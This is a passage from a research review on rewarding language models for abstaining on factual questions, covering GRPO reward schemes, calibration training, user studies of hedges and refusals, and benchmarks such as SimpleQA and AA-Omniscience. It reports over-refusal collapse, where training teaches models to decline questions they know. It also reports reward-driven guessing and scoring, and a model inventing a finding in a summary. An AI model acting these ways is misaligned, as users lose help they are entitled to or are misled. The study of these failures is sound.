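| Answer | Reward if abstaining counts as an error | Difference from average (−0.5) | Reward under +1/0/−1 | Difference from average (−0.375) |
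|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (2) | +1 | +1.5 | +1 | +1.375 |
| Abstention (1) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.375 |
| Wrong (5) | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.625 |

If abstentions count as errors, training discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong year. If a correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0, and an error −1, the abstention is 0.375 above the average and becomes more likely, while each error is 0.625 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.87 in the first case and 0.86 in the second) rescales these differences without changing which answers become more likely.

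Both schemes push hardest toward "1963". That helps with N but probably not with other novelists, whose birth years the model would have to learn one by one. The balance between answering and declining can carry over to them. Under +1/0/−1, the seven attempts add up to −0.375 and the abstention to +0.375, so this group moves the model slightly toward declining. If four of the seven attempts had been right, the average would have been +0.125, and training would have discouraged the abstention.

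### Results with the three-way reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues tested both schemes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *TruthRL* (2026, first released in September 2025). They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a language model grading the answers, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives average percentages when the models answered from memory, with abstentions calculated by subtraction.

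| Method | Llama: right | Llama: declined | Llama: wrong | Qwen: right | Qwen: declined | Qwen: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1 | 14.8 | 53.1 | 22.7 | 15.9 | 61.4 |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples | 19.9 | 46.6 | 33.5 | 9.8 | 78.9 | 11.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, abstention counts as an error | 36.7 | 0.0 | 63.3 | 28.6 | 0.8 | 70.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, +1/0/−1 | 31.0 | 48.5 | 20.5 | 18.6 | 68.5 | 12.9 |

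When abstentions counted as errors, both models almost stopped declining to answer. When the reward was +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, Llama gave about six fewer right answers per hundred questions, but also 43 fewer wrong ones. It declined about as often as the fine-tuned model but got 31% of the questions right instead of 20%, so it was better at choosing which questions to decline.

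With retrieved documents in the prompt, the three-way reward cut Llama's wrong answers from 54% to 19% and raised its right answers from 38% to 44%. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, Llama declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong. The reward also reduced wrong answers in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues also tried combining the reward with fixed labels. They gave a point for declining any question that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. With retrieval, this lowered the average score from 25.6 to 23.2. They suspect that the labels went out of date as the model changed during training.

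### A threshold fixed at one half

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR* that a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer sets a confidence threshold. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model should abstain whenever p is below 0.5. An operator who needed the model to answer only when it was at least 90% confident would have to train it with different rewards.

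Changing the reward for abstaining changes how confident the model should be before it answers. If an abstention earns *a* points, the model should answer when *p*, its chance of being right, is greater than (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *a* on CRAG, using Llama with retrieval. The last two columns show the score per hundred questions when each wrong answer loses one point or three.

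| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 | 34.7 | +3.1 |

They recommend a reward of zero, but their main measure subtracts one point per error, which favors the reward with a 50% threshold. When each error loses three points, the reward of +0.5 does best. Changing the reward therefore roughly adjusts how confident the model must be before it answers.

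Pan and colleagues propose an abstention reward of 1 − 2p, where p is the share of correct answers in the model's group of attempts at a question. They derive it by subtracting the gain that abstaining gives up, p, from the loss it avoids, 1 − p. The reward is therefore 1 for declining a question the model always gets wrong and −1 for declining one it always gets right.

This doesn't move the threshold, though they present it as an improvement on a fixed one. Attempting an answer still earns 2p − 1 and declining earns 1 − 2p, so the two are equal only when p is 0.5. The change only strengthens the incentive. For N's birth year, where p is 0.3, declining now beats guessing by 0.8 points instead of 0.4.

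In GRPO, the new reward also affects the other answers, because it raises the group average they are compared with. In the group of eight, two of the seven attempts were right, so the abstention would receive 0.43 instead of zero. The average would rise from −0.375 to −0.321, and the reward for each "1963" would exceed it by slightly less. When Pan and colleagues tried this version, average accuracy fell by 0.76 points. They therefore compute the advantages with the ordinary +1/0/−1 reward and add 1 − 2p to the abstention's advantage afterward.

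The gains were small. On AbstentionBench, which tests when models decline to answer, the adjusted method led to better decisions about abstaining than the +1/0/−1 reward on 17 of 31 question sets, and to higher accuracy on 11 of 24. Each result comes from a single training run of 20 steps, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### How training slides into refusing everything

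Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that the +1/0/−1 reward can teach a model to decline every question. They trained the same two models as Wei and colleagues, on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions. Abstentions rose quickly in the first steps while accuracy fell. With 64 questions per training step, the model soon declined everything. Every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the model stopped learning.

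They call this the "abstention trap" and trace it to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If six wrong answers score −1 each and two abstentions score 0, the average is −0.75, so each abstention is 0.75 above average and each error is 0.25 below. Training on such groups always pushes the model toward declining. Among the groups that affect how often the model abstains, these were the most common early in training, so the model learned to decline before it learned to recall more facts.

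Their remedy deducts a point for abstaining, just as for an error, when the group contains a right answer, and awards a point for abstaining when it doesn't. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a simpler reward, with one point for a right answer and none otherwise, so a group with no right answers has no effect. The second stage uses the new reward for every question.

This avoided that problem, but it also lowers the standard for answering. If the model attempts N's birth year eight times with a 30% chance of being right each time, at least one attempt will be right about 94% of the time, and abstaining would then lose a point. With seven other attempts in the group, answering earns a higher average reward than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above about 20%. The method would therefore train the model to guess "1963".

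The results on Natural Questions fit this. With the new method, Llama got 43% right and 17% wrong, compared with 35% and 12% under +1/0/−1. Qwen got 26% right and 24% wrong, compared with 12% and 5%. Gao and colleagues prefer their method based on a reliability score that penalizes frequent abstention. If each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, their method scores slightly higher than +1/0/−1 for Llama (26 against 23 per hundred questions) but lower for Qwen (2 against 7).

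Rewards can also cause the opposite failure, where a model never declines to answer. When Gao and colleagues used only the simpler reward in the first stage, their model stopped declining, and the second stage couldn't bring abstentions back because there were none left to reward. Jha and colleagues had the same difficulty with mathematics problems. Their model almost never said "I don't know" before training, and it declined none of the problems after training with an abstention reward of −0.25. A developer may have to use examples to teach a model to say "I don't know" before training it with rewards.

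### Why the slide doesn't correct itself

One might expect a model that declines too much to recover, since it would earn more by answering the questions it knows. In August 2026, Che and colleagues proved that it can instead keep drifting toward silence. Their proof requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that the model's average chance of being right is below the threshold.
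- The decision to answer depends on a limited internal signal that different questions share, so a push on one question affects others.
- Declining is a separate action that the model chooses instead of answering.

Suppose a training set has 80 questions that the model gets right 25% of the time and 20 that it gets right 97% of the time, like N's nationality. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, answering every question loses 21.2 points and declining every question scores zero. The best policy is to answer only the 20 easy questions, which gains 18.8 points. The model would learn that policy if it could adjust its behavior separately for each question. But when questions share a signal, training on the 80 hard ones can teach the model to decline the easy ones too.

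Once a model rarely answers, the reward does little to make it answer more often. If it answers with probability π, the training signal from the reward is proportional to π(1 − π). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but Che and colleagues show that the training signal from this penalty contains the same factor, so it also weakens as answers become rare.

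Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value toward zero because the model makes fewer errors. A developer who watches only the average reward would think training was going well.

Jha and colleagues tested a range of rewards, and their results fit the condition about average accuracy. On multiple-choice medical questions, their 2-billion-parameter Granite model started at 47% accuracy and their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at 68%.

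| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite declined | Qwen declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite refused far more often once the threshold rose above its starting accuracy. Qwen, whose accuracy was never below the threshold, kept answering most questions. The test had only about 100 questions, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

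Che and colleagues tested the mechanism on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. In the training set, the model had a 15–35% chance of answering correctly on four fifths of the questions and at least a 90% chance on the rest. It lost 4.5 points for a wrong answer, so answering would score better on average than refusing only when its chance of being right was above 82%. The model had to start each reply with either a token for answering or a token for refusing.

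The researchers then looked at 500 other questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would choose to answer fell from nearly 100% to under 1% in all three runs. The model still knew the answers, because it got 94–97% of them right when forced to try. In a control experiment, the researchers stopped the reward on the hard training questions from influencing the model and kept everything else the same. The median stayed at 100%, which is strong evidence that training on the hard questions had made the model stop choosing to answer the easy ones.

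A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. The model answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps and then began answering again. The 1.5-billion-parameter runs hadn't recovered after 8,000 steps. A model can therefore recover, but a developer would probably have stopped the training long before then.

These experiments matter because the proof covers only simplified models, not ordinary transformers, in which the same weights produce both answers and refusals. Che and colleagues didn't test free-form refusals, which don't begin with a choice between two tokens.

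### When the algorithm cancels the penalty

GRPO can also change the effective size of the developer's penalty. Suppose a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. Once the model declines most of the time, a typical group might contain seven abstentions and one answer. If the answer is wrong, the average reward is −1.125 and the standard deviation is 2.98, which gives the answer an advantage of −2.65. If it is right, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, which gives an advantage of +2.65, equal in size to the one for a wrong answer.

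The two pushes are equally strong, even though the penalty for the error was nine times the reward for the right answer. Dividing by the standard deviation removed the effect of the penalty's size. The algorithm treats any penalty the developer chooses as if it were 1, so the threshold becomes 50%. Che and colleagues confirmed this by exact calculation for penalties between 1 and 9.

For example, a model that is 80% confident of N's decade of birth should decline to give it when the penalty for an error is 9. GRPO pushes the model to answer when answers are rare and to decline, as intended, when they are common. The model should settle at roughly one answer per group, so its rate of answering would depend on how many samples the developer draws instead of on the size of the penalty. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restores the penalty's intended effect. The model can still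 stop answering altogether, though, as it did in the experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already left out that division.

### The successes that seem to conflict

Wei et al. and Pan et al. both reduced wrong answers without making their models stop answering. Che et al. give two reasons why this doesn't contradict their proof. Both studies used a penalty of 1, so GRPO had nothing to cancel. Their training questions may also have been easy enough, especially with retrieved documents, that a model would gain points on average by answering all of them.

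The published figures support this explanation. With retrieval, the Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained to answer everything got 60% of CRAG questions right, comfortably above the 50% threshold. Their training also collapsed when they replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based checker. Llama then declined about 96% of the questions and got essentially none right. They attribute this to the checker's poorer feedback. The checker could also have pushed the model's apparent accuracy below the threshold by rejecting correct answers because of their wording.

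But low average accuracy isn't enough to make a model decline every question. Before training, the Llama model that Gao and colleagues used got 39% of Natural Questions right and 55% wrong. After training with the +1/0/−1 reward, it declined 54% of the questions in their main comparison and answered most of the others correctly. Low accuracy is a warning sign, but it doesn't let a developer predict how often the trained model will decline.

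### Training a report of confidence instead

Che and colleagues propose removing the option to decline from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the operator applies a confidence threshold for declining only once people use the system. The reward combines the Brier rule with extra points for a right answer. Because the model always answers, every attempt gives it feedback about what it knows, and it can't get stuck declining during training.

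Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained a model in this way. Their reward is

reward = 1 if right, 0 if wrong − (stated confidence − 1 if right, 0 if wrong)²

If a model earns one point for a right answer and is penalized under the Brier rule for inaccurate confidence, it provably maximizes its reward by giving its most likely answer and stating its true chance of being right. The proof needs a scoring rule that limits how much a model can lose. The logarithmic rule, the same kind of penalty that pretraining uses, has no such limit. Under that rule, a model that answers "1963" and reports its true confidence of 30% would average 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 points. It would do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong, such as "1763", with zero confidence, which scores zero. Under the Brier rule, the honest answer averages 0.09 points and the deliberate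 error still scores zero.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. For each question, they supplied a set of paragraphs after removing both, one or neither of the two relevant ones. They compared the resulting model with one trained only to answer correctly. The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: right | Six other tests: calibration error |
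|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Rewarding calibration barely reduced accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to reason about its uncertainty, since adding that request to the other trained model lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points.

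An average error of 21 points on unfamiliar tests is still large. An operator who accepted only answers with at least 90% confidence couldn't rely on 90% of them being right. Damani and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. It might answer "1962" in one reply and "1963" in another, each with 60% confidence.

Che and colleagues recommend giving more weight to right answers than Damani and colleagues did. With equal weights, a model that is almost never right gains little by improving. Raising its accuracy from 0% to 1% adds only 0.0001 points on average. Doubling the reward for a right answer increases that gain to about 0.01.

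With this doubled reward, the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered at the 82% threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A 7-billion-parameter model, trained once, reached an answer rate of 98% and an accuracy of 94%. A probe estimated each model's confidence from its internal activations, so the results support training a confidence signal but don't show that a chatbot would reliably state its confidence in words.

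The method lets operators choose between declining and hedging. For N's birth year, the model should produce "1963" and a confidence of 30%. An operator could then show users "I don't know" or show them both the year and the confidence.

### Learned abstention against answer selection

In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared training a model to abstain with training a separate component to select its answers. Their selector let through more answers than a simpler filter, with fewer errors. They also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B to abstain, in four versions with three runs each. The versions differed in how many answers the algorithm compared at once and in how the confidence threshold varied during training.

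The table gives results on TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. Scores are per hundred questions, and a model that declines every question scores zero.

| Method | Answered | Wrong, among those answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 |
| Best version of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 |
| Filter using the original model's judgment | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 |
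| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious, but even its best version scored below the filter. The four versions ranked differently from run to run, so it's unclear from the study which design choices helped. The twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours, while training the filter three times took 1.9.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to reinforcement learning, because those runs used only 504 questions, while the selector used 2,000. On NQ-Open, the selector and all four versions of reinforcement learning scored lower than a model that declines every question would.

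Terven and colleagues identify one reason why the model may have learned little from the threshold. The threshold affects training only when a group of answers includes both attempts and abstentions. Under their scoring, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85 at a threshold of 85%, compared with 0.35 and 0.65 at a threshold of 65%. If all eight answers in a group are attempts and two are right, each right answer scores 0.75 above the group's average and each wrong one 0.25 below it at either threshold.

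### No separate results for recognized names

None of these studies reports results for recognized entities separately. Wei and colleagues singled out hard questions, and Pan and colleagues used a benchmark that groups questions by problems such as false premises and outdated information. Gao and colleagues sorted questions by whether any answer in the group was right. Che and colleagues came closest by drawing some questions from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure entities, but sorted them by the model's accuracy, not by whether it recognized the name.

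A model trained with any of these rewards could therefore have learned mainly to decline questions about unfamiliar names, just as a fine-tuned model might. The control experiment by Che and colleagues suggests a further risk. Penalties on hard questions also made the model stop answering easy ones, through a signal that the two kinds of question shared. If that signal is the familiarity of a name, penalizing wrong birth years for people like N could also teach the model to withhold their nationalities.

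## How people act on refusals and stated doubt

Whether a model should decline or hedge when asked for N's birth year depends partly on how readers react. They may ignore a hedge, and after a refusal they may turn to a chatbot that guesses.

### Hedges make people more careful

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges change what people do. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer unaided, and let everyone look things up. Three of the four groups also saw replies from a fictional search assistant. These replies were adapted from Microsoft Copilot's, and were right on four questions and wrong on four. One of the three groups saw only plain answers. The other two saw hedges on half of the answers, one group in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") and the other impersonally ("It's not clear, but…").

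| Group | Agreed with the assistant | Correct | Correct when the assistant was right | Correct when the assistant was wrong | Wish to use it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 3.36 |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% | – |

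First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9. They also made people less keen to use the assistant, though ratings of its trustworthiness hardly changed. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy, and none of their differences from plain answers was statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. The hedges improved accuracy because they made people warier of an assistant that was wrong half the time, and people with no assistant still did slightly better. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by about 8 points when the assistant was wrong and lowered it by 3 or 4 when it was right. If those effects held for a more accurate assistant, random hedging would lower people's accuracy once the assistant was right more than about 70–75%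 of the time. A model that is 97% sure of N's nationality should therefore state it without a hedge.

Part of the benefit probably came from people checking the answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the plain ones. People may check less often in ordinary life. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, notes that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

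### Noticing doubt and being able to use it

Wording strongly affects whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 4% and 68% is too big to be noise. "I'm not sure, maybe it's 1963" would lead most readers to disregard the year, which is reasonable for a guess that is probably wrong, but they would also disregard the decade, which is probably right.

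When a model's answers don't include statements of confidence or doubt, people are poor at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people judge answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each person saw 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence.

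With ordinary explanations, people scored 0.59 to 0.60 at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. A chatbot that surrounds a guessed birth year with two paragraphs about N's career could therefore make readers trust the guess more.

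Steyvers and colleagues also had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be right and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

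Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, mostly because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their new answers were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. They had only the model's reply and their own knowledge, whereas Kim's participants could search. So a hedge seems most useful to someone who can check another source, as the biographer can with the birth registers.

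### Hedges in the wrong places

In these experiments, the researchers chose where to put the hedges, whereas a real model has to place its own. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares the two situations. When the researchers put hedges on every turn where the model was wrong and on no others, people's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%. Their acceptance of correct turns fell only from 79% to 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

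The model's own hedges were less accurate, with 29 on wrong turns and 13 on correct ones. Acceptance fell by about 16 points on the errors it flagged and by about 18 points on correct turns overall. Neither drop was statistically significant, and there were few turns. Still, the pattern fits the worry that when a model is poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, its hedges make people more suspicious of everything it says. In N's case, people would doubt the nationality because the model had hedged the birth year badly.

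### People dislike refusals more than false answers

Refusals avoid this confusion, but people don't like them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, on topics such as health, law and finance. Depending on the group, the system declined to answer zero, two or four questions, with or without giving a reason. Half of its answers were true and half were false. People rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

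People were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. They rated false answers as less accurate than true ones but still preferred them to no answer. Based on the published averages, satisfaction was roughly 3.8 for true answers and 3.0 for false ones in the group that saw no refusals. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised the score from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare. When refusals were more frequent, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 wasn't significant.

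These ratings matter to developers who train models on what users say they like. On the figures above, a system that answers 70% of questions correctly and the rest wrongly would have an average user satisfaction of about 3.5. If it behaved perfectly and declined only the questions it would have got wrong, the average would fall to about 3.0. Training on such ratings would teach the model to guess N's birth year.

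The refusals didn't make people trust the other answers more, either. People were right to see no difference, because half of the answers given were false in every group, whether or not the system sometimes declined. The study therefore doesn't show whether readers would come to value a model that declines at the right moments. It also found that people with a strong need for definite answers rated the refusing systems lower overall and were worse at telling true answers from false ones, so they may need refusals more than other readers do.

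Most older preference data concerns refusals made for reasons other than missing knowledge. Nahar and colleagues cite Pasch, who found that users rated models much lower for refusing on ethical grounds, and Zheng and colleagues, whose participants preferred full compliance to any form of refusal. People who resent being lectured about a dangerous request may react differently when a model says it doesn't know when a novelist was born.

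None of these experiments included a partial answer, and no published experiment seems to have compared a refusal, a hedged answer and a partial answer to the same question. Researchers could easily do this by showing people "I don't know", "probably 1963, but I'm only 30% sure" or "in the 1960s", asking them to write a short biographical note about N, and counting how many notes contained a wrong year. Until someone does, the claim that readers can't drop the uncertainty from a partial answer is only a sensible guess.

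### Whether users would leave

In a September 2025 essay for *The Conversation*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected on commercial grounds to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues that models should answer only above a confidence threshold. Xing argued that users want confident answers to any question, and that working out whether a model is sure enough takes extra computation. *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* summarizes Xing's central prediction that users could quickly become frustrated and leave if ChatGPT admitted ignorance just 30% of the time.

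Nahar's results support the part about frustration. For difficult questions, 30% isn't obviously too high, since reaching a 5% error rate in the simulation by Yona and colleagues would mean declining about 60% of questions. But most people don't mainly ask chatbots hard factual questions. Many want help with writing or code, and many of the facts they ask for are ones the model holds. The share of refusals they would meet depends on this mix of requests, and Xing's 30% figure is based on an assumed mix.

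The claim that frustrated users would leave is the weaker part of the argument. Nobody has published usage data showing that people abandon a chatbot because it admits ignorance. Participants in a paid study can't switch to a rival, and they don't suffer for believing a false answer, as real users sometimes do. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* found that, among people who use AI to find facts, 21% of those who often met hallucinations rated their trust in chatbots at least 6 out of 10, compared with 35% of those who rarely or never met them. Hallucinations may therefore reduce trust too, although distrustful people may also notice more errors. The comparison included only people who were still using AI, so it doesn't show whether hallucinations make users leave.

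An experiment on financial advice gives some reason to doubt that people become less willing to take an AI's advice when it sometimes withholds it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement saving. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two of the eight, close to Xing's 30%. Instructions had told this group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial expertise highly, the rate was 53.3% when the AI had sometimes abstained and 38.2% when it had always advised. Among the others, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that wasn't significant.

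Wolczynski and colleagues think that silence spared the self-rated experts the effort of weighing every recommendation. But the experts may instead have tired of the other AI's recommendations. On the two decisions where the first AI stayed silent, the other recommended one particular good option whatever the person had chosen, even if that choice was already sound. Acceptance didn't fall sharply after a quarter of the replies were refusals, and giving the reason in advance may have helped. Xing's objection applies best to a bare "I don't know" from a chatbot that has always answered before.

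### What readers can learn from experience

People probably won't learn which of a chatbot's answers to believe if they never find out which ones were wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes two versions of an experiment in which people discussed questions with an assistant. When people got feedback after each conversation, their reliance came to depend on how good the assistant had been. Without feedback, repeated exposure changed nothing, and the assistants moved people's confidence toward the assistants' position by 43 to 46 percentage points regardless of their record. Someone who asks about N's birth year rarely learns the correct answer later, so they have little chance to discover whether answers marked "30% sure" are right 30% of the time.

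The answers people get now make this learning harder. Full Fact found inconsistent answers in its daily tests, and it also looked at transparency, including whether chatbots communicated uncertainty. No chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions, but they cited sources unevenly, and one failed to give a coherent answer. The errors about rules that differ across the UK resemble cases of partial knowledge, because the chatbot gave a real fact without saying where in the UK it applied.

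Unhedged answers can also make readers less likely to admit that they don't know something. In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked difficult questions, chosen because the AI's advice on them was wrong, and let people decline to answer. People who had that advice almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing errors helped, but people with the advice still declined far less often than those without AI. This is a strong argument against an unhedged "1963", since a reader who would have left the year blank may now fill it in. The experiments don't show whether hedging or declining is better, because they compared AI advice with no AI.

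### Whether a familiar subject helps

A familiar subject could affect readers in two opposite ways. They might accept "I don't know" about an obscure novelist but find it absurd about a well-known one, because they expect a chatbot to know about famous people. Or they might know enough about the well-known novelist to catch a mistake. Nobody appears to have tested either idea by varying how well known the entity is. Nahar and colleagues excluded trivia and obscure topics, and the financial experiment measured how expert people felt, which isn't the same as recognizing a name.

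Readers who know the subject can sometimes catch a model's error. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarize a paper on poetry and environmental change. The summary included a finding that poetry boosts memory by 27%, which appears nowhere in the paper. Illingworth caught the error only because the paper was Illingworth's own. But most people who recognize N's name know much less about N than Illingworth knew about the paper. They may have read two of the novels and remember the nationality, which would let them catch a mistake about a fact the model already has. They could not catch a wrong birth year, since they presumably asked for it because they didn't know it.

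## Measuring justified doubt separately from over-refusal

When a model says "I don't know", a tester can find out whether it had the answer by making it answer anyway. The best-known tests of factual knowledge count how often a model declines without checking whether it knew the answer.

### Three labels for every reply

Most of these tests follow SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024 and described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Human trainers wrote questions with a single undisputed answer, and other trainers answered them independently. OpenAI kept a question only if both answers matched and at least one of four replies from its own models was wrong. A ChatGPT-based judge labels each reply from a tested model as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

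*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the original 4,326 questions to 1,000. It removed questions with doubtful answers, as well as near-duplicates (119 of the original questions were about when a Colombian municipality was founded). It also gave the judge clearer instructions. If N was born in 1963, those instructions lead to the following labels.

| Reply about N's birth year | Label |
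|---|---|
| "1963." | Correct |
| "My best guess is 1963, but I'm only about 30% sure." | Correct |
| "My best guess is 1962, but I'm not sure." | Incorrect |
| "1962, 1963 or 1964. I'm not sure which." | Not attempted |
| "In the 1960s; I don't know the exact year." | Not attempted |
| "I don't know." | Not attempted |
| "I don't give out people's birth dates." | Not attempted |

A hedge on a single answer never changes its label, so a model doesn't score higher for hedging the birth year and stating the nationality plainly. The last four replies give the user very different information but get the same label. Haas and colleagues use "Hedged" as the heading for the share of questions a model didn't attempt.

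The main result is an F-score, which combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right. If c is the share of all questions it gets right and a is the share it attempts, the F-score is

F = 2c/(1 + a).

Attempting one more question raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above F/2. Gemini 2.5 Pro led SimpleQA Verified in September 2025 with an F-score of 55.6%, so any guess with more than about a 28% chance of being right, including 1963 for N, would have raised its expected score. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing and credit Kalai with pointing this out. They suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers as an alternative. Kalai later argued that most benchmarks reward guessing.

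Models with nearly the same F-score can also behave very differently. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.2%. Per hundred questions, Opus 4 got 19 right and 16 wrong and declined the rest, while Flash got 28 right and 69 wrong. Flash clearly guessed too much for most uses. But these figures don't show whether Opus 4 declined too often, because we don't know how many of the declined questions it could have answered.

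### A net score and a hallucination rate

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a test that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, software and other fields. The judge has a fourth label, for partial answers, and the test reports two main scores besides accuracy:

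net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + declined)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. It doesn't measure how often users would see a wrong answer. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, at 26%, but it got only 16% of the questions right, so it got about 22% of all questions wrong.

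Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero at launch, the highest being 4.8, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the question set. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones.

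Models have still improved a great deal. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between the two implies that it got about 12% of the questions wrong. Since it failed to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate was roughly 57% (12 out of 21). Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters can't hold many facts of this kind, so it presumably achieved that rate by declining nearly every question.

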